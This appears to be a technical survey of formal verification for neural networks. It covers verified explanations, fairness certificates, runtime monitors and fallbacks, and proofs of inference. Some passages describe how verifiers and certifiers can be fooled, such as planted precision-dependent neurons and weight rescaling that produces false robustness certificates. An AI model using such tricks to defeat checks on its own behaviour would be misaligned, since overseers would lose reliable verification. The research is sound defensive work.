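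Each counterexample shows what the network would have decided if certain pixels had been different. For one handwritten 1, the explanation included background pixels that had to stay dark to rule out an 8, a 5 or a 2. A person explaining the same decision would probably point only to the pen stroke.

### Faster explanations

VeriX took an average of 14 minutes for each traffic sign, almost all of it spent on verifier calls. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) describes VeriX's successor, VeriX+, which lets groups of features vary together and uses binary search to find groups for which the verifier can prove that the decision won't change. Two later methods are faster.

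The first, FaVeX, comes from *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (December 2025). It starts with binary search but switches to checking one feature at a time once a single feature fails, because large groups of irrelevant features are rare after that point. It also reuses the branches from the verifier's previous proof. To find a counterexample, it starts from the input that came closest to being one in the previous check and varies only the new feature. This step produced most of the gain on small networks.

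On large networks, the usual definition of an explanation can also include pixels only because a check timed out. For a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, the standard search took four hours per image and kept 452 of the 784 pixels, all because of timeouts. FaVeX can use a looser definition that puts such pixels in a separate "unknown" group and lets them vary in later checks, which widens the range of inputs and makes counterexamples easier to find. Of the 457 pixels it then kept on average, 207 had a counterexample and 250 were unknown.

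Fixing both groups still guarantees the decision, but a counterexample no longer proves that a feature is relevant under the usual definition. In a nine-feature example based on breast cancer data, feature 8 is irrelevant under that definition but has a counterexample under the looser one, because feature 7, whose check timed out, is also allowed to vary.

The table compares FaVeX with binary search on the same verifier. The last two rows use the looser definition, and each is an average over only three images.

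| Network | ReLUs | Parameters | Images and ε | Pixels kept | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | 31,000 | GTSRB, 0.05 | 352 | 345 s | 26 s |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | 157,000 | GTSRB, 0.1 | 287 | 477 s | 30 s |
| Seven layers | 230,000 | 17 million | MNIST, 0.25 | 457 | 9,165 s | 4,447 s |
| Seven layers | 230,000 | 17 million | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 733 | 8,284 s | 6,533 s |

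*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, March 2026) uses linear relaxation to free many features with one calculation. For the two-input network with ε = 0.4, the relaxation gave a lower bound on the margin of 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.4, which is 0.6 at the actual input. Freeing x1 can lower this bound by at most 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, leaving 0.4. Freeing x2 as well could lower it by another 0.6, to below zero, so FAME frees x1 and keeps x2. An exact verifier would free both, because the decision is stable throughout this range.

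For an image, FAME frees the pixels with the smallest effects until it has used up the bound, then computes a tighter bound and repeats. An optional final run of VeriX+ removes any pixels that the loose bounds left in. The table gives average results for four networks with only about 20 ReLUs each.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
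| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME's explanations are smaller than VeriX+'s in three of the four cases, even before the final run. They can be smaller because VeriX+ only guarantees that no input can be dropped from its explanation, and checking the inputs in a different order can lead to a smaller set. For the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were about 20 pixels larger, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller.

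Boumazouza and colleagues also ran FAME on a small residual network for CIFAR-10, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. The main stage took 32 minutes per image and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. The reported average for the full procedure is only 241 pixels freed. Since the last stage can only free more pixels, the two averages probably cover different images. With either average, more than half the image remains in the explanation. Most people would get little use from a list of 500 pixels, so formal explanations seem better suited to decisions based on a dozen named facts, such as whether to approve a loan.

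### Individual fairness

Checking whether one decision is fair is the same kind of problem, except that we choose in advance which features to free and then check whether the decision can change. *FairQuant* (2024) defines a classifier as individually fair for an input if changing only a protected attribute, such as race or gender, never changes the output. This check usually needs no verifier. If the attribute has five possible values, running the network once with each value is enough.

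*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) connects this definition to explanations. In its example, a college admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission has two minimal explanations: grades and exam, or grades and hometown. The decision is unbiased because her grades and exam result would have been enough regardless of her sex or hometown. Darwiche and Hirth proved that a decision is biased exactly when every minimal explanation contains a protected feature.

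VeriX returns only one explanation, which for Lisa could be grades and hometown. That explanation would show that the classifier is biased, but not that her own admission was. If VeriX keeps hometown, it has found a counterexample, an input that gets a different decision. Resetting hometown to its actual value in the counterexample restores the original decision, so the inputs before and after the reset differ only in hometown but get different results. To test Lisa's own decision, we should free the protected features first, while all the others are still fixed.

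### A loan refusal

Suppose a lender computes this score, with yearly income and debt payments in thousands, and approves the loan if it is positive:

score = income − payments − 15 × district − 2 × foreign worker

"District" is 1 for people in a part of the city where most residents are foreign workers, and 0 for everyone else. A foreign worker who lives there, earns 30 and pays 20 scores −7, so the lender refuses the loan.

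If only foreign-worker status changes, the score rises to −5 and the lender still refuses. This proves that the applicant's status alone did not cause the refusal. But if the district can change too, the score rises to 10 and the lender approves. The narrower check succeeded because it held the district fixed, and district is closely correlated with the protected feature, foreign-worker status.

A verifier can test whichever specification it is given, but someone has to decide which features may vary and by how much. If foreign workers earn less because of discrimination, for example, perhaps income should vary too. Raising it by 6 and changing the applicant's status gives a score of 1, enough for approval even in the same district. If income could rise without limit, every refusal would fail the check.

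The proof also covers only this applicant. A similar applicant who is also a foreign worker, earns 36 and pays 20 has a score of −1. If they were not a foreign worker, their score would be 1, so their refusal is biased even by the narrow definition.

### Fairness between similar applicants

A verifier becomes necessary when continuous features such as income can vary too. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020) sets a threshold for each feature and requires the same decision for any two people whose features differ by no more than those thresholds. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) computes a similar guarantee for one applicant. For each value of the protected attribute, it finds a distance within which changes to the other features cannot alter the decision. The smallest of these distances is the certificate.

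The radius depends on both the model's fairness and the applicant's distance from the cut-off. An applicant who only just qualifies gets a small radius even from a model that ignores the protected attribute. Yadav and colleagues found larger radii for networks trained with more regularisation, which earlier research had linked to fairness. But regularisation also tends to make decisions more stable in general, so this result is weak evidence that the radius measures fairness.

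On a German credit dataset, each certificate took about 70 seconds, including a cryptographic proof that lets the applicant check the certificate without access to the model's weights. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of at most eight units each, and the method may be impractical for very large ones.

Other researchers try to prove fairness for every possible applicant at once. *Fairify* (2022) does this with an SMT solver, dividing the inputs into regions and removing the parts of the network that are inactive in each. Such proofs often fail because one unfairly treated applicant anywhere in the input domain refutes the claim. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) reports an attempt to verify 25 networks that proved none fair, found counterexamples for 19 and left 6 undecided. Many individual decisions by those networks may still pass the check.

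## Running the checks in a live system

A system that checks each decision at inference time needs a plan for the ones that fail. If the check proves the property, the system accepts the decision. "Refuted" and "unknown" usually lead to the same action, because neither result provides a certificate. A lender can pass the application to a loan officer, and a program that reads scans can abstain and leave the scan to a doctor. Both need enough staff to handle the reviews. If 5% of 10,000 daily decisions fail, people have 500 to review each day. A moving robot can't wait for a reviewer, so it needs an automatic fallback.

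### The Simplex design

Control engineers used fallbacks long before neural networks were common. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor hands control to a simpler controller when the machine may be about to become unsafe. Engineers verify only the monitor and the simple controller, so the complex one can be a neural network of any size. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual reason for such designs, which is that robots often contain complex off-the-shelf components that are hard to verify in advance.

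The fallback must be able to keep the machine safe no matter what state the machine is in when the monitor switches to the fallback. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop. Its monitor starts a new check every second, and each check takes up to a second. The result of one check may therefore arrive two seconds after the sensor reading used for the previous check. The robot can travel 4 metres in that time, so a check should pass only if the next 6 metres are clear. If checks started every 0.1 seconds and finished within 0.1 seconds, 2.4 metres would be enough. A slow verifier therefore makes the robot stop more often, even if all the verifier's answers are correct.

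The fallback also has to start if the verifier crashes or misses its deadline, which requires a separate timer. The fallback shouldn't rely on whatever made the decision doubtful. If an attacker has altered the camera image, a fallback that steers by the same image is no safer. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a warehouse robot but not for an aircraft in flight.

*Certified Control* requires the complex controller to find evidence that its action is safe, while a small monitor only checks that evidence. Checking evidence is usually much easier than finding it, so the monitor can be fast and simple enough to verify. The paper reports tests in simulation and on a small racecar, using laser distance measurements for one kind of evidence and camera images of the lane for another.

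### A cascade of checkers

Fast sound checks send some stable decisions to the fallback unnecessarily, and exact checks are slow. Mangal and Păsăreanu (2022), in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-Time Certification of Local Robustness*, combine them:

1. A fast sound check runs first. If it certifies the decision, the system accepts it.
2. Otherwise, an attack searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, the system uses its fallback.
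3. If the attack finds nothing, an exact verifier tries to settle the case.

The cascade was tested on two small networks, one for handwritten digits and one that predicts how alert a driver is. The fast check used a Lipschitz bound, and both networks were trained to suit it.

| Network and radius | Certified by fast check | Refuted by attack | Settled by exact verifier | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
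| Digits, 0.3 | 92.11% | 7.12% | 0.76% | 0.01% |
| Digits, 1.58 | 45.02% | 49.52% | 5.28% | 0.18% |
| Driver alertness, 0.05 | 54.36% | 35.77% | 8.49% | 1.38% |
| Driver alertness, 0.15 | 42.19% | 45.68% | 10.9% | 1.23% |

Some cases remained unsettled because the exact verifier, Marabou, can't represent a Euclidean ball. It searched for counterexamples in a box inside the ball and for proofs on a larger box containing the ball, and sometimes found neither.

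The exact verifier ran on at most 12% of inputs, so Mangal and Păsăreanu consider the cascade practical. They also argue that the exact verifier is important for avoiding unnecessary fallbacks, but their results give little support for this. Nearly every case the verifier settled had a counterexample. It proved robustness for about two of the 11,819 driver inputs at radius 0.05, and for none in the other three rows. Even if all the unsettled decisions were robust, the fast check alone would have caused false alarms on at most 1.4% of inputs.

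This is probably because the training favours networks whose stable decisions the fast check can certify. On an ordinary network, the fast check would reject many more stable decisions, and the exact verifier could certify some of them.

The larger problem is that many decisions really are fragile. At radius 0.15, nearly 57% of the driver inputs had a counterexample. The network is meant for cars that sometimes ask the driver to take over, so if its prediction is unreliable, the car can't assume the driver is a safe fallback.

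### Average delay and worst-case delay

The following rates and times are invented. Suppose the fast check takes 2 milliseconds and certifies 80% of decisions. The attack takes 50 milliseconds and finds counterexamples for another 15%. The exact verifier takes 600 milliseconds on average and stops after 1,000. It handles the remaining 5% of decisions, proving 2% of the total, refuting 2% and timing out on 1%. Suppose too that the decisions it times out on are robust, so sending them to the fallback is a false alarm.

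The average delay for the full cascade is 2 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.05 × 600 = 42 milliseconds. The table compares this with two simpler arrangements. It assumes that the exact verifier would also refute the 15% of decisions that the attack refutes, and would take the same average time on them as on the decisions it already handles.

| Checks | Average delay | Worst-case delay | Sent to fallback | False alarms |
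|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 2 ms | 2 ms | 20% | 3% |
| Fast, then exact | 122 ms | 1,002 ms | 18% | 1% |
| All three | 42 ms | 1,052 ms | 18% | 1% |

The attack doesn't change what the system does with any decision. It cuts the average delay by about two thirds but slightly raises the worst-case delay.

A lender could easily accept a one-second delay, but a controller that has to act every 100 milliseconds could not. The 42-millisecond average does not solve this problem, because 5% of decisions reach the exact verifier with only 48 milliseconds left. Such a system would probably do better to run only the fast check live and run the other two later to collect counterexamples for its developers. An attacker could also slow down the full cascade by sending inputs that reach the exact verifier.

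### Reusing proofs

Different inputs often produce similar values inside a network, so a verifier can sometimes reuse part of an earlier proof. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) do this with templates in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*. A template is a box of values at some layer for which a verifier has already proved the decision. If the bounds for a new input fall inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

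For the two-input network at (0.5, 0.5), changes of up to 0.1 put h1 between 0.8 and 1.2 and h2 between 0 and 0.2. The margin, h1 − h2, is also positive throughout a larger box, with h1 from 0.5 to 2 and h2 from 0 to 0.4, so we can store that box as a template for class A. If the next input is (0.8, 0.7), the same changes put h1 between 1.3 and 1.7 and h2 between 0 and 0.3. These ranges fit inside the template, which proves the decision even though the two squares of inputs don't overlap.

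Most work on reuse concerns many checks on a single image. For example, proving that no 2 × 2 patch can change the classification of a handwritten digit takes 729 proofs, one for each position. In one test, templates covered 94% of these proofs and cut the time per image from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds.

A live system mostly needs reuse between different inputs, where the gain was smaller. Fischer and colleagues built templates from training images and used them on the 10,000 MNIST test images. With changes of up to 0.05, 60.6% of the images matched a template, but the average time fell only from about 29 to 24 milliseconds. The templates were at the third and fourth of five layers, so little work remained to skip after a match. Images that match no template take slightly longer than they would without templates, so reuse doesn't improve the worst case.

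*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, August 2026) examines when reusing proofs saves time. If all L layers take equal time, a match at layer k saves (L − k)/L of the work. A 90% match rate at layer 5 of 7 therefore saves about 26%, while a 60% match rate at layer 2 saves about 43%. Matches at early layers save the most but are usually rarer. Reuse helps only if the time saved exceeds the time spent making and searching templates.

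Das and colleagues ran 750,000 checks per network, all on the same ten images, in 48 combinations of network, verifier and method for generating the checks. Each check allowed a particular set of pixels to take any value. A fixed policy from earlier research, with one template at each of layers 2 and 3, was 1.91 times faster than no reuse at best and 14% slower at worst.

According to the paper, much of this variation comes from unstable ReLUs. If a ReLU is unstable in a check, it must also be unstable in any template that contains that check's bounds. When different checks have different unstable ReLUs, a template that covers all the checks has many unstable ReLUs, and its bounds are usually too loose to prove anything.

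The program FastCert tries templates on 200 sample checks per image, then chooses which layers to use or turns reuse off. It was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy on average. Where reuse could not help, FastCert reduced the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6%.

These gains are modest and may not carry over to a live system. FastCert's 200 sample checks add little work compared with the 75,000 checks it then runs on the same image. A system that runs one check per input would have to choose its templates in advance, and the study did not test reusing templates between inputs.

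### Comparing each decision with earlier ones

Another approach looks for inconsistencies between decisions the system has actually made. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that stores every input and output. When a new decision arrives, Clemont searches for earlier inputs that are within a set distance of the new one but got a different output. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and lists them for a person to examine. The same search can reveal an unstable image classifier or a lender that treated two similar applicants differently.

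Clemont doesn't need access to the network's weights, so its running time depends on the size of each input and the number of stored decisions rather than the number of parameters. To speed up the search, Clemont can index older inputs so that it compares each new input with only some of them. It rebuilds the index only occasionally and searches the most recent inputs one by one.

The table gives results for image classifiers with up to 366 million parameters and for small networks trained on the Adult and COMPAS datasets. Adult contains census records for predicting income, and COMPAS contains criminal records for predicting reoffending. The times are for a simple search through all stored inputs.

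| Data | Decisions | Violations, weaker model | Violations, more robust or fairer model | Time per decision | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 0.95% | 0.20% | 3.7 ms | 2.2 GB |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 | 0.34% | 0.32% | 5.5 ms | 2.1 GB |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 0.77% | 0.19% | 260 ms | 64 GB |
| Adult | 48,800 | 23.2% | 2.5% | 0.7 ms | 0.25 GB |
| COMPAS | 6,200 | 55.4% | 40.6% | 0.3 ms | 0.22 GB |

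The fairness results depend heavily on the model. The networks in the last two rows come from one research project. Networks from another project had violations on at most 1.8% of decisions on the same data.

Clemont can detect a violation only after the network has made both decisions. Suppose the two-input network receives (0.5, 0.02) and chooses class A. A robustness check with ε = 0.1 would reject this decision at once, because (0.5, −0.02) is in class B. Clemont raises an alarm only if an input like (0.5, −0.02) also arrives, and by then the system may have acted on the first decision.

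Clemont has a serious weakness against attacks. The image tests included deliberately altered pictures, but a real attacker would normally send only the altered version. Unless the history contains the original or something very close to it, Clemont has nothing to compare the altered version with. It also misses errors that the network makes consistently, such as refusing every similar applicant for the same bad reason.

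An alarm proves that the model is not robust everywhere, which is true of every useful classifier. The two inputs may lie on opposite sides of a reasonable cut-off, so a person still has to decide whether either decision was wrong.

### Verifying a control certificate just ahead of the system

For a machine that moves, the monitor can instead check the states it may soon reach. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, do this for control certificates. These are functions that show a controller is safe, rather than results about single decisions. The kind they use, a barrier function B, has to meet three conditions:

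- B is zero or positive in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- While the controller is running, B never falls from zero to a negative value.

If all three conditions hold, the machine can never reach an unsafe state. But B is often a neural network, and proving the conditions for every possible state can take too long. In one test, a standard verifier had not finished after two hours on a barrier function with eight layers of 16 units.

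The monitor checks only a small region at each step. From the current state and the known limits on the controls, it computes a region containing every state the machine could reach within a set time. If this region includes no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise, it finds the part of the boundary B = 0 that lies within reach and checks the conditions there. Because B is built from ReLUs, it is linear within each small piece of the state space, which makes each piece quick to check. If a condition fails, the monitor triggers the fallback.

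The monitor must look far enough ahead to cover the time the fallback needs plus two observation intervals, for the same reason that the warehouse robot needed extra clear space. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor then warns in time, provided that the predicted region contains every reachable state and each check finishes within one interval.

They tested it in a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with 0.1 seconds between control actions. Looking up to 20 seconds ahead took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. This average is well within the interval, but it doesn't show that every check finishes on time, which the proof requires. Checks take longest when the satellite is near the boundary, which is when a late warning would be most dangerous.

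One of the barrier functions, with 16 layers, was known to be invalid. The monitor found a violation in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 of them when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A short horizon can therefore miss a fault until the satellite is close to it. A long horizon gives earlier warnings but also covers many states that the satellite will never enter, so some of the extra warnings may be unnecessary.

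The monitor also relies on a model of how the satellite moves. If a thruster fails in a way the model doesn't cover, the satellite can leave the predicted region without warning. Even a correct warning may come too late for the fallback to turn the satellite back before it crosses the boundary.

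## From the mathematical network to the program that runs

Like the satellite monitor, a proof about a neural network relies on a model of the real system. Most proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of almost every operation. The program that runs therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

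### Rounding and the order of additions

Float32, a common 32-bit number format, keeps 24 significant binary digits. The next number it can store after 2^24 (16,777,216) is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again. As a result, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0 in float32 but 1 in float64, which keeps 53 digits. The order of operations also matters, because 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 equals 1 in both formats.

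A neuron can add up hundreds or thousands of products. The order of those additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. Changing the order normally changes the result only slightly, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that an attacker can amplify the difference. The researchers added a neuron to a classifier for handwritten digits. The neuron computes a sum like the one above, and its result switches the rest of the network between normal and wrong answers. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in float64 and 0.11% in float32. In another, the switch depended on the order of additions. With one software library on a graphics processor, that network classified 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

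Ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including DeepPoly and β-CROWN, all wrongly certified images on the networks whose behavior depends on numerical precision. They also all failed on a network with a particularly difficult sum whose result depends on the order of addition. The second failure is more theoretical, since that sum caused no wrong answers in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried.

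These verifiers can be sound for the real-number network but unsound for the program. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2^24, then −2^24. In float32 this order gives the exact sum, 512, so interval bounds computed in the same order contain only 512. If the program adds 2^24 before the ones, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0, which is outside the bounds.

Bound propagation is sound for the program if it performs operations in the same order, and with the same precision and rounding, as the program does. This requires the program to always add numbers in the same order, and many GPU programs don't. For those programs, the bounds have to cover every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest result is NP-hard.

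### Bugs in a certifier

Ordinary programming errors can also make a certifier issue false certificates. Tobler and colleagues examined the code that Leino and colleagues published for globally robust networks. This code certifies a decision when the decision's margin exceeds a Lipschitz bound times ε.

Tobler and colleagues took a digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. Since max(0, z/2) is half of max(0, z), the network still computes the same function. But the certification code miscalculated the Lipschitz bound when weights were small, producing a value that was far too low. It reported the network as both correct and certified at ε = 1.58 on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images.

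A second bug made the code certify any output whose scores were all equal, at every radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such an output. A third problem was that rounding could reduce the Lipschitz bound to zero in networks with tiny weights.

The method itself was also unsound. The code estimated spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how much it stretches. This approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes the Lipschitz bound too low. Tobler and colleagues switched to Gram iteration, which approaches it from above:

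1. Start with the weight matrix, A = W.
2. Replace A with AᵀA, which squares its spectral norm. Repeat this k times.
3. Take the square root of the sum of A's squared entries, which is never less than A's spectral norm.
4. Undo the squaring by taking k more square roots.

The first layer of the two-input network has a spectral norm of √2, or about 1.41. The upper bound on it is 2 for k = 0, then 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48 for k = 1, 2 and 3. Stopping early gives a smaller certified radius but never a false certificate.

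The new certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker for proofs about code. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so its arithmetic has no rounding error. The proof guarantees that every certificate is correct if the network also runs in exact arithmetic.

### False certificates from a verified certifier

Networks in use compute with rounded numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the verified certifier and found that its safety margin is not always large enough to cover the rounding error. This margin exists because a Lipschitz certifier usually underestimates how robust a decision is.

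A certificate for the two-input network can fail if a million is added to both hidden units. The exact function doesn't change, because the margin is h1 − h2 and the millions cancel. At (0.5, 0.04), the exact margin is 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08 and the Lipschitz bound is 2, so the certified radius is 0.04. But float32 numbers near a million are 1/16 apart. At (0.5, 0.02), which is 0.02 away, the hidden units should be 1,000,000.52 and 1,000,000.48, and both round to 1,000,000.5. The computed margin is zero and the program chooses class B, so the certificate is false.

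Murray first tried three ordinary image classifiers. Counterexamples existed only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii, the search found no counterexample among ordinary 8-bit images for any certified test image.

Murray then altered the MNIST digit classifier as in the example, adding a million to every unit of the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of those, an attack found an image within 0.3 that the float32 program classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier and 370 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. An attack can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

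A larger Lipschitz bound would not fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's repair keeps the exact network's Lipschitz bound L and adds two error terms to the check:

margin > L × ε + E1 + E2

E1 bounds the rounding error in the margin at the actual input, and E2 bounds it at every other input within ε. The exact margin at the actual input is therefore at least the computed margin minus E1. At a nearby input, the exact margin can be lower by at most L × ε, and rounding can lower the program's margin by at most another E2. The program's margin at the nearby input is therefore at least the margin computed at the actual input minus (E1 + L × ε + E2).

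In the example, each hidden unit can be off by 1/32, so E1 and E2 are each about 0.0625. At (0.5, 0.04), the hidden units round to 1,000,000.5625 and 1,000,000.4375, so the computed margin is 0.125. The margin does not exceed E1 + E2, so the new check certifies nothing.

For a deeper network, the program bounds the rounding error layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies the bound from the previous layer by roughly the current layer's spectral norm, then adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of the layer's values. These bounds hold for every order of additions, so the program does not have to find the worst one. It also checks that no value becomes too large for the number format.

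The table shows the share of test images certified, whether or not they were classified correctly. The last column uses an extra run of the network in float64 to measure some of the errors instead of assuming their worst-case values.

| Data | ε | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with float64 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
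| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the data rather than the size of the network, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same design. CIFAR-10 images have many more values than EMNIST images, so the rounding errors are larger relative to the small radius.

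The new check takes two to eight milliseconds per input on a laptop. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, loses many more certificates. On CIFAR-10, the share of images it both classified correctly and certified fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though the test left out some of the rounding.

In float64, accounting for rounding did not reduce the number of certificates, so a small network can avoid the problem by using more precise numbers. But large models usually run in 16 bits or fewer to save time and memory, and Murray's method certified nothing in float16.

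The proof assistant Rocq checked Murray's theorems, but the program that implements them is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The theorems also assume standard rounding, so a certificate may not hold when software replaces very small numbers with zero or a processor uses lower precision inside a calculation.

### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

A general verifier is much larger than a Lipschitz certifier and much harder to prove correct. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) used Dafny to verify the part of one tool that divides the input region into pieces. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that check each piece.

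Developers therefore rely on testing, but they often don't know the right answer to a hard problem. If one verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof could still be wrong. In the 2023 VNN-COMP competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem on a set of vision transformers, and the organisers only later found that those results were unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this in *SoundnessBench* by planting the counterexamples themselves. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and the right answer at other points that an attack would find. They then used strong attacks to remove the counterexamples that were easy to find, which left 206. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases has a bug.

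α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly certified all ten cases on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces blocks of values with their averages. Both verifiers compute bounds with the same library, which assumed that the blocks never overlap. The blocks did overlap in these networks, so the library was analysing a different network. Its developers have fixed the bug. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, wrongly certified 29 of 30 cases on three other networks, for reasons that are still unknown.

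Errors remain common despite VNN-COMP's heavy penalty for wrong answers. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for 8 of the 13 tools. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had 1. Rounding also makes the judging harder. The organisers now run each counterexample through one fixed version of the network software, but a point very close to the boundary between classes might be classified differently on another computer.

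### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can also output its proof for a much simpler program to check. A bug in the verifier then does no harm, because the checker rejects a faulty proof. For example, the verifier could output the earlier two-case proof for the two-input network at (0.5, 0.5), where each input can change by up to 0.4:

- If x1 ≥ x2, a counterexample needs 2·x2 ≤ 0, but x2 is at least 0.1. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 0.2 ≤ 0, which is impossible.
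- If x1 < x2, a counterexample needs x1 + x2 ≤ 0, but both inputs are at least 0.1. Adding all three inequalities again gives 0.2 ≤ 0.

The verifier only has to output the two cases and the multipliers, which are 1 and 2 for the first case and 1, 1 and 1 for the second. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the sums are impossible. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

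The checker must itself be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's original checker is part of the verifier itself and uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a later checker with a machine-checked proof of its correctness. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as exact fractions.

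Proofs can be very large because branch and bound may produce thousands of cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes steps the final result doesn't depend on. This cut average proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, while the verifier took 7% to 20% longer. A live system would still have to wait for the verifier to find the proof.

A checked proof can also be about the wrong network. Developers usually write a network in one program, export it to a file and give the file to a verifier, and each step can change details such as how a layer treats the edges of an image. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by defining the network once in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Lean can interpret the same definition with real numbers, float32 numbers or intervals, and it checks certificates from outside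 verifiers against that definition. But the proof doesn't cover the fast GPU routines that TorchLean can call, so users must still trust that those routines match the definition.

### Proving that a stated model produced the output

A user of an online model has a more basic problem, because the provider could secretly run a smaller model or change the reply. A cryptographic proof of inference can rule this out. *zkComposer* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which works roughly like this:

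1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This is a short code computed from the weights, and finding different weights that match it is practically impossible.
2. When a prompt arrives, the provider runs the model and records its intermediate values.
3. The provider computes a proof that these values follow from the committed weights and the prompt, and that they lead to the reply.
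4. The user's software checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. It does not need the weights.

Random tests let the software check a long calculation without repeating it. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The software can pick a random vector r and test whether A(Br) equals Cr. This takes far fewer operations than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C almost always fails the test. Proof systems use more elaborate tests of this kind for every step of the network.

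Rounding is a problem here too, because the proof needs exact equations. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) replaces the usual floating-point model with an integer version, which the provider must use to answer users. For Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the integer version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

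The table shows proving times for models of different sizes. The GPT-2 times come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and the Llama 2 time from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Solberg gives the figures for Sable and for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

| System | Model | Parameters | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 0.1 billion | 16 tokens | 104 s |
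| DeepProve | GPT-2 Medium | 0.4 billion | 16 tokens | 222 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 s |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 7 billion | one run | 388 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | about 220 s |

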